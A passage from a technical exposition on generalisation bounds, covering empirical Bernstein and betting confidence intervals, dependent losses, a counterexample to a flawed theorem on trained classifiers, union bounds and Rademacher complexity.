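E[exp(λᵢ(R(f) − ℓᵢ) − ψ(λᵢ)(ℓᵢ − cᵢ)²)] ≤ 1.

The variance has disappeared, and the observed square (ℓᵢ − cᵢ)² stands in its place. Multiplying over the examples and applying Markov's inequality, as in Chernoff's method, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss exceeds the weighted average of the losses by at most

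(ln(1/δ) + Σ ψ(λᵢ)(ℓᵢ − cᵢ)²) / Σ λᵢ.

The two-sided version has ln(2/δ). Any rule for choosing λᵢ from earlier losses is valid, but a good one makes the interval narrower. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend √(2·ln(2/δ)/n) divided by the standard deviation estimated so far, capped at a value such as 1/2. In the running example, this weight settles near 0.27 and the half-width is about 0.0030.

The interval depends on the order of the examples. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that averaging over many random orders neither helps nor hurts.

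### Intervals from betting

The second construction drops the exponential and works directly with 1 + λy. For each candidate value m of the expected loss, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. The gambler chooses λᵢ before seeing the loss ℓᵢ, which then multiplies the capital by 1 + λᵢ(ℓᵢ − m). If m is the true expected loss, the game is fair, and the capital has expected value 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The confidence interval consists of every m for which the capital has not yet reached 1/δ.

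The gambler covers both directions by betting half the money that the expected loss is above m and half that it is below. The interval need not be symmetric around the empirical loss. For the 0-1 loss with the best constant bets, it is the interval from the Chernoff bound, which runs from 0.0075 to 0.0129 for 100 errors in 10,000. Betting helps more with surrogate losses, which take many values, because the bets adapt to the spread of the losses.

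The drawback is that no formula gives the endpoints, so a computer has to search for them, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out. *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas* (2023), a published response to their paper, judges that the new methods beat the best known bounds, sometimes by a wide margin, even when the sample size is fixed in advance.

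The table compares the two-sided limits for 100 errors in 10,000 at δ = 0.05.

| Method | Requires σ | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | no | 0.0136 |
| Maurer and Pontil | no | 0.0040 |
| Same proof without the simplifications | no | 0.0034 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, closed form | no | about 0.0030 |
| Betting, best constant bets | no | 0.0025 below, 0.0029 above |
| Bernstein | yes | 0.0028 |
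| Normal approximation | yes | 0.0020 |

Most of the gap between these bounds and the normal approximation now comes from requiring the bounds to hold for every bounded loss, and very little comes from not knowing σ.

### Sharper limits on σ itself

Maurer and Pontil's limit on σ is loose because it depends only on σ. How precisely we can estimate σ² depends on how much the squared deviation (ℓ − R(f))² varies, which can be very little even when σ is large. For example, if a classifier always predicts +1 and the labels are evenly split, the squared deviation is 1/4 for every example.

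Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, estimate this variation from the data too. They apply the closed-form method to the squares (ℓᵢ − cᵢ)², where cᵢ again comes from earlier losses. Each square has expected value σ² plus the squared error of cᵢ. For an upper limit on σ² we can ignore the extra term, because it is never negative. For a lower limit, they bound it with Bennett's inequality, which contains σ², and solve the resulting quadratic equation. They give this correction only a fraction 1/ln n of δ, so the correction does not affect the width in the limit of large n.

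For large samples and losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, Maurer and Pontil's simplified interval for σ² is about 7.7 times as wide as the new one. Half of that factor comes from the last simplification in their proof. In the running example, the new interval is about half as wide as theirs.

A better limit on σ improves only the range term of the bound on the gap. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas note that the older bound on the gap also becomes sharp if the limit on σ gets a shrinking share of δ. In the running example, giving the limit on σ one tenth of δ lowers the two-sided limit only from 0.00342 to 0.00335. *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) extends empirical Bernstein bounds from numbers to self-adjoint operators, which generalise symmetric matrices to infinitely many dimensions.

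### What breaks when losses are dependent

Dependence between messages can increase the variance of the empirical loss while barely changing the sample variance. Suppose again that every message in the file of 10,000 appears twice. The variance of the empirical loss is then 2σ²/n, but the expected value of V_n is σ²(n − 2)/(n − 1), almost the same as without duplicates. The two-sided bound still gives about 0.0040, while the correct value, computed from the 5,000 distinct messages, is 0.0062.

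In the extreme case of one message copied 10,000 times, V_n is always zero and the bound is 0.0010. The true gap is 0.01 if the classifier gets the message right and 0.99 if it doesn't, so the bound fails every time.

The losses need not be fully independent, however. The methods of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas only require each loss to have expected value R(f) given all the earlier losses, so the size of its deviation from R(f) may still depend on those losses. Duplicates violate this condition, because the first copy determines the loss on the second.

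### Cross-validation scores

K-fold cross-validation divides a sample into K parts, called folds. It trains K models, each on all folds but one, and tests each model on the fold left out of its training. With five folds, any two models share three quarters of their training examples, and every example used to test one model is also used to train the other four. The K scores are therefore generally dependent.

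Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, warns against applying an empirical Bernstein bound to such scores as if they were independent. Suppose each of the K scores has variance s² and any two have correlation ρ. Their average has variance s²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The usual estimate of this variance, the sample variance of the scores divided by K, has expected value s²(1 − ρ)/K. With K = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the true variance is 0.6s², while the estimate averages 0.1s², a sixth of that. Positive correlation raises the variance of the average but lowers the expected sample variance, because the scores tend to be closer together.

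Gorriz expresses the loss of information as an effective number of folds,

K_eff = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.5 this is 1.7 for five folds and 1.8 for ten, and it never exceeds 2. The formula uses the correlation between the folds' gaps, which nobody observes because they involve the expected losses of the K models. Bengio and Grandvalet had shown that a single run of cross-validation gives no unbiased estimate of the variance of its result. Using the formula therefore requires outside information, such as a separate test set or a model of the dependence.

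Another of Gorriz's bounds does not require knowing the correlation. It uses Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product of dependent quantities by their separate averages. With equal weights, this gives the same limit as a single fold of n/K examples, so with five folds Hoeffding's term is √5 times larger. In simulations with an expected loss of about 0.22, this bound on the expected loss averaged 0.609 with 50 examples and 0.261 with 5,000, while the bounds that ignored the dependence averaged about 0.40 and 0.24. A version that estimated the dependence and added a safety margin gave the useless value 1 at every sample size.

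The naive bounds did not visibly fail in these simulations. The lowest coverage of the empirical Bernstein bound on cross-validation scores was 93.3% against a target of 95%, and with at most 60 repetitions the shortfall could be chance. The bound's slack can also hide the effect of some correlation, because in a large sample its variance term is about 1.5 times the one-sided normal limit, which is enough to cover a variance 2.2 times the assumed value.

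Gorriz's version of the bound also has smaller constants than the proved one, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ) and a range term of 2·ln(1/δ)/(3n). These constants are too small even for independent losses. For the classifier with a 1% error rate and 200 messages, the bound gives a limit of 0.00999 when the sample has no errors. This is just below the true error rate, so this bound also fails in 13% of samples. Maurer and Pontil's limit for such a sample is 0.043.

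### Data that restart at random times

Time series need a different approach because consecutive examples depend on one another. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) treats processes that start afresh at random moments, as a queue does whenever it empties. The stretches between restarts, called cycles, are independent of one another, although observations within a cycle may depend strongly on each other.

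They compare the total loss in each cycle with the cycle's length times the long-run average loss R(f). The difference has mean zero and is at most the length of the cycle, for losses between 0 and 1. To handle very long cycles, they choose a cut-off u in advance. Let D be the total length of the completed cycles, H the sum of the squared lengths of those no longer than u, and T the total length of the longer ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss over the completed cycles differs from R(f) by at most

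(3√(H·ln(J/δ)) + 2u·(ln(J/δ) + 1))/D + (N·β(u) + T)/D.

Here N is the number of cycles, including the unfinished one, and J is a known number that grows like ln(n/u). Everything is observable except β(u), the expected cycle length with lengths of u or less counted as zero.

This bound accounts for dependence using the observed cycle lengths, which improves on earlier results that require unknown measures of how fast dependence fades. However, it does not use the variance of the loss. If every cycle has length 1, so the examples are independent, the bound gives 0.077 in the running example, and a version with a tuning parameter fixed in advance gives 0.0275. Hoeffding's limit is 0.0136, so the bound is of little use for independent data.

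The cycle lengths determine how many independent examples the data are equivalent to. In one of Banerjee and Alquier's cases, a customer arrives in each time slot with probability p, and serving each customer takes two slots. At p = 0.4 the mean cycle length is 3, but the mean squared length is 63 because a few cycles are very long. The main term of their bound on the mean gap is then √21 (about 4.6) times as large as for independent data, which is equivalent to having 1/21 as many examples.

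If long cycles are exponentially rare, the unknown term β(u) is harmless, because with a suitable cut-off it shrinks like (ln n)/n, faster than the main term. It can matter if the probability of a cycle longer than t falls only like t^(−α). For α between 1 and 2, the bound on the mean gap shrinks like n^(−(α−1)/α), and β(u) can be as large as the other terms. At α = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. Even in the favourable cases, leaving out β(u) gives an interval whose confidence level is correct only in the limit of large samples, as Banerjee and Alquier acknowledge.

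## Why the bound for a fixed classifier does not cover a trained one

The bounds so far hold only for a fixed classifier. Training chooses a classifier for its low empirical loss, so that loss is often below the classifier's expected loss. Li and colleagues nevertheless state their main result for a classifier from a class F, such as all networks of a given shape, and use it as a guarantee for trained networks. The result is false as stated, and the error comes from applying a bound for one classifier to a whole class.

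### The theorem

The theorem involves two losses. Let err(f) be the error rate of f, and let err\* be the lowest error rate that any function can reach. R(f) and R̂(f) are the expected and empirical surrogate loss, and R\* is the lowest expected surrogate loss that any function can reach. In this notation, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

err(f) − err\* ≤ ψ⁻¹(2LB·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·max σ(f)/√n + min R(f) − R\*).

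The maximum and minimum run over all classifiers in F, and ψ is an increasing function that depends on the surrogate loss. The first two terms are twice the Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound, with 2LB as the range. The remaining difference, min R(f) − R\*, is the approximation error, which is the gap in risk between the best classifier in F and the best function of any kind.

The variance term contains the largest σ(f) in the class, not the σ of the trained network, so even if the theorem were true, finding a network whose loss varies little would leave the bound unchanged. Lowering the bound requires changing the class or reducing the variance of the empirical loss for every f in it. Li and colleagues intend their sampling method to do the latter.

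### From surrogate loss to error rate

The proof begins with the inequality

err(f) − err\* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R(f) − R\*),

which Li and colleagues take from earlier work on convex surrogates. To see where ψ comes from, consider a single input whose label is +1 with probability η, where η is above 1/2. Predicting −1 there instead of +1 raises the error rate at that input by θ = 2η − 1.

The average surrogate loss at this input, for a score s, is ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s). If φ is convex and decreasing at zero, this average is smallest for some positive score or approaches its lowest value as the score grows. Among scores of zero or less, which give the wrong prediction, s = 0 gives the lowest average loss, φ(0). The average loss of a wrong prediction is therefore at least ψ(θ) above the lowest possible average, where ψ(θ) is φ(0) minus that lowest average.

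For the exponential loss, the lowest average loss is 2√(η(1 − η)), which equals √(1 − θ²), so ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). For the hinge loss, the lowest average loss is 2(1 − η) = 1 − θ, so ψ(θ) = θ. Since ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality extends the result from one input to the average over all inputs.

*Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) lists ψ for these two losses and for the truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − z)². The next table adds the logistic loss and shows how large the excess error rate can be when the excess surrogate loss is 0.01 or 0.0001.

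| Loss | ψ(θ) | Excess error at 0.01 | Excess error at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Truncated quadratic | θ² | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.141 | 0.0141 |
| Logistic | ((1 + θ)·ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)·ln(1 − θ))/2 | 0.141 | 0.0141 |

For every loss in the table except the hinge, a hundredfold smaller surrogate excess reduces the limit on the error rate only tenfold.

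### The convergence rate

Li and colleagues conclude that the error rate of the classifier with the lowest empirical loss approaches the optimum at the rate 1/√n. The theorem does not imply this for the exponential loss, which they use in their experiments. The terms inside ψ⁻¹ shrink like 1/√n, but ψ⁻¹(t) is close to √(2t) for small t, so the bound on the error rate shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

Suppose scores never exceed 1 in absolute value and the approximation error is zero. The exponential loss then has L = e and σ at most 1.18. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms inside ψ⁻¹ add up to at most 0.157, which ψ⁻¹ converts to a bound of 0.54 on the error rate. With a million examples, the terms add up to at most 0.0157 and the bound is 0.18. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the limit on the sum by a factor of ten, but the bound on the error rate by a factor of about three.

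No general conversion from excess exponential loss to excess error rate can improve on the square root. If the label is +1 with probability 0.51 at every input, a classifier with scores just below zero has an excess exponential loss of only 0.0002. But it always predicts −1, so its error rate is 0.02 above the optimum, which equals √(2 × 0.0002).

An additional assumption about the labels recovers the 1/√n rate. If the more likely label has probability at least 0.9 at every input, then θ is at least 0.8. Because ψ(θ)/θ increases with θ, every wrong prediction raises the surrogate loss by at least ψ(0.8)/0.8 = 0.5 times as much as it raises the error rate. The excess error rate is therefore at most twice the excess surrogate loss. The hinge loss gives the 1/√n rate without this assumption.

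The approximation error does not depend on n, so more data can bring the bound to zero only if the class F contains functions whose expected surrogate loss is arbitrarily close to R\*.

### From excess loss to the largest gap

The proof continues with two standard steps. Li and colleagues split the excess surrogate loss R(f) − R\* into the estimation error, R(f) − min R(f), and the approximation error, then bound the estimation error by twice the largest gap in the class.

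This second step requires f to be f̂, the classifier in F with the lowest empirical loss. The theorem as worded allows any f in the class, but the claim is false for a poor f. For example, if every label is +1, the classifier that always predicts −1 has an error rate of 1 regardless of the sample. Li and colleagues refer to the empirical minimiser right after the theorem, so it is fair to read the theorem as a statement about f̂.

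Let f° be the classifier in F with the lowest expected loss. Then

R(f̂) − R(f°) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f°)] + [R̂(f°) − R(f°)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because f̂ has the lowest empirical loss. The other two are each at most the largest gap in F, which gives the factor 2.

Any bound for a fixed classifier covers the last bracket, because f° depends on the distribution but not on the sample. The difficulty is in the first bracket, where the same sample is used both to select f̂ and to compute its empirical loss.

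The rest of the proof applies the Lipschitz, McDiarmid and Jensen steps to a single f, which bounds the gap for that f. Li and colleagues then take the largest value of this bound over F and substitute it for the largest gap.

### Each classifier separately or all at once

For each f, the three steps show that the gap exceeds its limit in at most a fraction δ of all samples. These bad samples can differ between classifiers. With enough classifiers, almost every sample can be bad for at least one of them, and training may select such a classifier.

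Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess labels by independent fair coin tosses, and n = 10,000. At δ = 0.05, the Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound on the gap between empirical and expected error rates is 0.0172. For any one classifier, the gap exceeds this bound with probability about 0.0006, far below 0.05. But in about 43% of samples, at least one of the 1,000 exceeds it. The classifier with the fewest errors typically has an empirical error rate of about 48.4%, although all of them have an expected error rate of 50%.

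*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains the difference between fixed and trained classifiers through the law of large numbers. The ordinary law implies that the empirical loss of any fixed classifier approaches its expected loss as the sample grows. Learning by minimising the empirical loss requires a uniform law, under which a single large sample is representative for all classifiers in the class at once.

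The mistake in the proof can be narrowed down further. Let G be the largest gap in F. A swap of one example changes every gap by at most M/n, so it changes G by at most M/n as well. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to G directly, and with probability at least 1 − δ

G ≤ E[G] + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Only the bound on the mean fails for a trained classifier. Jensen's inequality bounds each classifier's mean gap, and hence the largest of these means, max E[gap]. The theorem requires a bound on the mean of the largest gap, E[max gap], which is never smaller and can be much larger. For the 1,000 guessing classifiers, max E[gap] is 0.0040 and E[max gap] is about 0.017.

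Jensen's inequality also applies to G and gives E[G] ≤ √E[G²], but E[G²] still has to be bounded. With m classifiers, G² is at most the sum of their squared gaps, so E[G] is at most √m·σ/√n, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the loss in the class. For a million classifiers with σ = 0.0995, as in the running example, this bound is 0.995. Bounding the variance of each classifier's loss therefore does little to limit the largest gap in a large class.

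### A counterexample

Let the inputs be uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and let every label be +1. Take the hinge loss, and let F be the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1. All of the theorem's assumptions hold, with L = 1 and B = 1. The function that always equals +1 has zero hinge loss and makes no errors, so R\*, err\* and the approximation error are all zero.

Let f̂ be the function that equals +1 on the n training inputs and −1 everywhere else. Its margin is 1 on every training example, so its empirical loss is zero, the lowest of any function in F. A new input matches a training input with probability zero, so on new data f̂ has margin −1 and hinge loss 2, and its error rate is 1.

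Since ψ(θ) = θ for the hinge loss, the theorem bounds this error rate by its first two terms. The loss lies between 0 and 2, so σ(f) is at most 1, and at δ = 0.05 the bound is

2·√(2·ln 20/n) + 2/√n ≈ 6.9/√n.

At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.07, but the true error rate is 1 for every sample. The bound is below 1, and therefore wrong, for every n ≥ 48.

In this example, the largest mean gap of any single classifier in the class is at most 1/√n, or 0.01, but the mean of the largest gap is 2. Reducing variance cannot help here either, because the empirical loss of f̂ is zero in every sample and its loss on new data is always 2. If f̂ were wrongly treated as fixed, Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound would limit the gap to 0.002.

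*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a similar example with the 0-1 loss. The inputs are again uniform, and the label is −1 for inputs below 0.5 and +1 for those above. The classifier memorises the training labels and predicts +1 for every other input. Its empirical error rate is zero and its expected error rate is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the algorithm chooses among classifiers with equal empirical loss, so the example stands even if a sensible algorithm would choose the function that always equals +1, which also has zero empirical loss. Every algorithm fails on a slightly different example. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely inputs, and a coin toss fixes the label of each in advance. Let F contain all functions from these inputs to +1 or −1, so that one of them labels every input correctly.

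A sample of 10,000 examples gives no information about the labels of the other inputs, so any algorithm gets about half of those labels wrong on average over the coin tosses. For at least one labelling, its mean error rate is therefore about 1/2. If the theorem applied to the trained classifier, the error rate would be below 0.07 with probability 0.95, so the mean would be at most 0.12.

The algorithm cannot succeed here because F is too rich. For smaller classes, the largest gap tends to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory* recounts a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis that, apart from trivial cases, the expected loss of the empirical minimiser approaches the lowest in the class exactly when the largest gap tends to zero.

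### Testing on a held-out sample

The simplest valid fix is to hold out some examples, train on the rest, and compute the empirical loss only on the held-out examples. These are independent of the training sample, so the trained classifier is fixed relative to them. Every bound for a fixed classifier then applies, with n as the number of held-out examples, regardless of the size of the class or how the algorithm works. In the counterexample with labels of +1, a single held-out example would be enough to show the loss of 2.

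Holding out a test sample leaves fewer examples for training, and the test sample is smaller than the full data set. Suppose we hold out 2,000 of 10,000 examples and the trained classifier has an error rate of 1%. The Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound is 0.0296, compared with 0.0132 for 10,000 test examples. If the classifier makes 20 errors on the held-out sample, Maurer and Pontil's two-sided bound on the gap between its test error and its true error rate is 0.0117.

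A held-out sample lets us estimate the trained classifier's error, but not how far that error is above the lowest possible error. It therefore cannot replace the theorem's bound on this gap, err(f) − err\*.

The guarantee also covers only one classifier. If we test 100 models on the same held-out sample and keep the best, our choice depends on that sample, so we are again judging a classifier on data used to choose it, though on a smaller scale.

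### Counting the classifiers

The other simple repair makes the bound hold for every classifier in a finite class. It uses the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs by the sum of their probabilities. If F contains m classifiers, we allow the bound for each to fail with probability δ/m. The probability that any of them fails is then at most δ, however the failures overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F therefore satisfies

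|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ σ(f)/√n + M·√(ln(m/δ)/(2n)).

Since this bound covers every classifier in the class, it covers whichever one training selects. For a finite class, the same change repairs the theorem of Li and colleagues if ln(1/δ) is replaced with ln(m/δ) and f is taken to be the empirical minimiser. Jensen's step is then valid because it is applied to one classifier at a time.

The McDiarmid term depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm. In the running example, the term is 0.0122 for one classifier, 0.0290 for a million and 0.0391 for a trillion. For 100 models tested on 2,000 held-out examples, it is 0.0436, compared with 0.0274 for one model.

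The class must be fixed before we see the sample. If the results of earlier models influence the design of later ones, the union bound has to cover every model that some possible result would have led to, not only the models we actually tested.

For the 0-1 loss, we can also bound how far the trained classifier's risk is above that of f°, the best classifier in a class of a million. Doubling the two-sided Hoeffding limit on the largest gap between empirical and true risk gives 0.059 at n = 10,000. Only the trained classifier needs a bound that covers the whole class, and an ordinary one-sided Hoeffding bound is enough for f°. Giving each bound half of δ reduces the limit to 0.043.

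The shares of δ need not be equal, as long as we choose them before seeing the sample. Suppose we give half of δ to one classifier that we expect to do well and divide the other half among the million. The McDiarmid term for the favoured classifier falls from 0.0290 to 0.0136, and for the others it rises only to 0.0296.

The union bound is nearly tight when classifiers make errors independently. For the 1,000 guessing classifiers, it gives a 95% limit of 0.0230 on the largest gap, and the true limit is about 0.0203. The bound is loose when classifiers are similar. A million classifiers that differ only on inputs that almost never occur have practically the same gap, but the bound is as large as it would be if their errors were unrelated.

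This makes simple counting unsuitable for most trained models. A linear classifier with 1,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, belongs to a class of up to 2^32,000 classifiers. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the McDiarmid term for the 0-1 loss is 1.05, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 1. For the class of all functions on a trillion inputs, the repaired theorem gives a bound of about 23,500, so it correctly gives no guarantee.

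If the weights can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and so is ln m. The general solution is to return to G, since McDiarmid's inequality already applies to it, and bound E[G] in terms of how well the class can fit random labels.

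## Bounding the largest gap in a class: Rademacher complexity

The standard bound for trained classifiers applies the same three tools as the derivation by Li and colleagues to the largest gap in the class instead of the gap of one classifier. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof into concentration, symmetrisation and a reduction to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) gave an early version in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*.

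Training usually makes a classifier look better than it is, so the important quantity is

G⁺ = sup (R(f) − R̂(f)), taken over all f in the class F.

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no member of the class exceeds. It equals the maximum if there is one, but an infinite class may not have one.

### McDiarmid's inequality for the supremum

Like the largest gap G, the supremum G⁺ changes by at most M/n when we replace one example, even if a different classifier now attains it. Suppose three classifiers have differences of 0.0090, 0.0100 and 0.0120, and M/n is 0.0001. After the swap, the largest difference must lie between 0.0119 and 0.0121. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

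G⁺ ≤ E[G⁺] + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The second term is the same as for a fixed classifier, so the size of the class affects only E[G⁺].

Some infinite classes need a technical condition, because the supremum of uncountably many random quantities may not have a well-defined probability distribution. In their computer-checked proof, Sonoda and colleagues first treat countable classes, then extend the result to classes whose functions vary continuously with a parameter and for which a countable set of parameter values comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition because rational weights can approximate any others.

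### Symmetrisation

The mean E[G⁺] still contains the unknown R(f). Symmetrisation removes it with a ghost sample, a second sample of n independent examples that exists only in the proof. Let R̂′(f) be the empirical loss on the ghost sample and E′ the average over ghost samples. Then R(f) = E′[R̂′(f)], and

E[G⁺] = E[sup E′[R̂′(f) − R̂(f)]] ≤ E[sup (R̂′(f) − R̂(f))].

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because a supremum is a convex function of the values it is taken over. On the right-hand side, the choice of f can depend on the ghost sample, so the result is at least as large as on the left. For the same reason, if we toss two fair coins and count heads as 1 and tails as 0, each coin has mean 0.5, but the larger of the two results has mean 0.75.

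Write ℓᵢ(f) for the loss of f on example i and ℓᵢ′(f) for its loss on ghost example i. All 2n examples are independent and have the same distribution, so exchanging example i with its ghost does not affect any probabilities. The exchange reverses the sign of ℓᵢ′(f) − ℓᵢ(f) for every f at once. We can therefore multiply each of these differences by a random sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, without changing the mean of the supremum:

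E[sup (R̂′(f) − R̂(f))] = E[sup (1/n)·Σ sᵢ(ℓᵢ′(f) − ℓᵢ(f))].

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can separate the ghost losses from the real ones. The two parts have the same mean, because −sᵢ has the same distribution as sᵢ. This gives E[G⁺] ≤ 2·Rad(ℓ∘F), where

Rad(ℓ∘F) = E[sup (1/n)·Σ sᵢℓᵢ(f)]

is the Rademacher complexity of the losses of the classifiers in F. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F therefore satisfies

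R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2·Rad(ℓ∘F) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This bound holds for the whole class at once, so it covers a trained classifier. Kakade notes in *Bounded Differences, Rademacher Averages, and ℓ1 Regularization* that the same argument bounds R̂(f) − R(f).

### What Rademacher complexity measures

The definition works for any class of functions, with f(xᵢ) in place of the loss. If every f predicts +1 or −1, the average of sᵢf(xᵢ) is 1 minus twice the error rate that f would have if the signs were the labels. Therefore

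Rad(F) = 1 − 2·E[lowest error rate in F on random labels].

A single classifier gets half the random labels wrong on average, so its complexity is 0. The class of all functions can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so its complexity is 1. If the best classifier in a class gets 45% of random labels wrong on average, the complexity is 0.10.

For the 0-1 loss, the complexity of the losses is half that of the predictions, because the loss is (1 − y·f(x))/2, so the class term 2·Rad(ℓ∘F) equals Rad(F). If the class can only reduce the error on random labels to 45%, the class term is 0.10.

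The bound also gives the right answer in the earlier counterexample, where F contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, every label is +1 and the loss is the hinge loss. The loss on each training input can be anything from 0 to 2, independently of the others. Its correlation with the random signs is largest when the loss is 2 where the sign is positive and 0 where it is negative, so Rad(ℓ∘F) = 1. The class term is therefore 2, which equals G⁺.

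For a finite class of m functions, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity. Let W_f be the average of sᵢf(xᵢ), and let c² be the largest mean square of any function in the class on the sample. For every t > 0,

e^(t·E[max W_f]) ≤ E[e^(t·max W_f)] ≤ Σ E[e^(t·W_f)] ≤ m·e^(t²c²/(2n)).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all m, and the third is Hoeffding's lemma. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives

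Rad(F) ≤ c·√(2·ln(m)/n).

For the 1,000 guessing classifiers with n = 10,000, this is 0.0372, about 2.3 times the true mean of G⁺, which is about 0.0162. Symmetrisation contributes a factor of 2 and Massart's lemma the remaining 1.15. Adding the confidence term gives a limit of 0.049, compared with 0.022 from the union bound. Binghamton University's *Rademacher complexity* also finds that this route gives the same rate as the union bound but a larger constant. The union bound is therefore better for a small finite class.

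### Estimating the complexity from data

The Rademacher complexity is an average over both samples and signs. Averaging over the signs alone, with the observed sample held fixed, gives the empirical Rademacher complexity. Replacing one example changes the empirical complexity by at most M/n, so McDiarmid's inequality also shows that it is close to its mean. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, state the resulting bound for losses between 0 and 1. Its confidence term is 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.041 in the running example instead of 0.012.

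Bartlett and Mendelson proved that even a single draw of the random signs gives a good estimate of the complexity. Computing this estimate requires finding the function in F that best fits the signs, which is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes, so people usually bound the complexity by a formula instead. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that Massart's lemma and the contraction lemma below hold for each fixed sample, while symmetrisation requires the average over samples.

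Definitions of Rademacher complexity vary, so combining constants from different sources requires checking that their definitions match. Sutherland (2023) notes in *Rademacher Complexity* that many sources put an absolute value around the sum. With the absolute value, a class containing only the constant function 1 has a complexity of 0.008 at n = 10,000 instead of zero. Bartlett and Mendelson use the absolute value and multiply the sum by 2/n instead of 1/n.

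### The contraction lemma: from losses to scores

For a fixed classifier, the Lipschitz constant only served to bound the range M, which we can usually compute directly. For a class, it does something that the range cannot do. If the loss φ(y·f(x)) is a function of the margin with Lipschitz constant L, the contraction lemma, due to Michel Talagrand, states that

Rad(ℓ∘F) ≤ L·Rad(F).

This removes the loss and the labels from the problem and leaves only the scores.

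The proof replaces the losses one example at a time. Hold the signs of all other examples fixed, let T(f) be their contribution to the sum, and let u(f) be the margin of f on the first example. Averaging over the first sign gives

½·sup [φ(u(f)) + T(f)] + ½·sup [−φ(u(g)) + T(g)],

where f and g can be different members of F. We can combine this into one supremum over pairs, of

½·[φ(u(f)) − φ(u(g)) + T(f) + T(g)].

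The Lipschitz condition bounds the difference of the two losses by L·|u(f) − u(g)|. Swapping f and g doesn't change T(f) + T(g), so we can call the function with the larger margin f and drop the absolute value. The expression then separates again into two suprema, with φ(u) replaced by L·u. Repeating this for every example replaces every loss with L times the margin. The labels then drop out, because sᵢyᵢ is a random sign just like sᵢ.

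As in the swap argument for a fixed classifier, L is the slope with respect to the score, not the weights.

### Linear classifiers

Let F contain all linear scores f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most W, and suppose that no input is longer than X. For given signs, the sum of the sᵢf(xᵢ) is w·v, where v = s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ. It is largest when w has length W and points in the same direction as v, so the supremum is W times the length of v:

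Rad(F) = (W/n)·E‖v‖ ≤ (W/n)·√(E‖v‖²) ≤ WX/√n.

The first inequality is Jensen's. The second comes from expanding ‖v‖² into n squares ‖xᵢ‖² and cross terms sᵢsⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent with mean zero, so E‖v‖² is the expected sum of the squares, which is at most nX².

Counting classifiers gave a useless limit of 1.05 for a linear classifier with 1,000 stored weights, but this bound depends only on lengths, not on the number of weights. Bartlett and Mendelson use the same calculation for kernel methods, which are linear classifiers on transformed inputs that can have infinitely many coordinates.

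Jensen's inequality is used here as it was for a fixed classifier, where it bounded the mean gap by σ(f)/√n. But the second moment is now the mean squared length of the inputs, E‖x‖², and the variance of the loss no longer appears in the bound. Two data sets with the same inputs therefore have the same class term, even if a classifier can predict the labels perfectly in one and the labels are coin tosses in the other.

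The second moment of the inputs also differs from their variance. If every input is the same vector of length X, the inputs have no variance, but for large n the complexity is still 0.80·WX/√n. The class can give that input any score between −WX and WX, so it can fit whichever random label happens to be more common.

Other limits on the weights give other formulas. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most W₁ and no input coordinate exceeds X₁ in absolute value, Sonoda and colleagues prove in Lean that the complexity is at most

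W₁X₁·√(2·ln(2d)/n),

where d is the number of coordinates. The best weight vector for any signs puts all its weight on one coordinate, so Massart's lemma applies to just 2d functions. Suppose a spam filter has one coordinate for each of a million words, equal to 1 if the word occurs, and each message contains 100 different words. With W₁ = 10 and n = 10,000 the formula gives 0.54, while using lengths gives 10 × 10/100 = 1. Awasthi and colleagues show that the logarithm in this formula is necessary in general.

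### Numbers for the logistic loss

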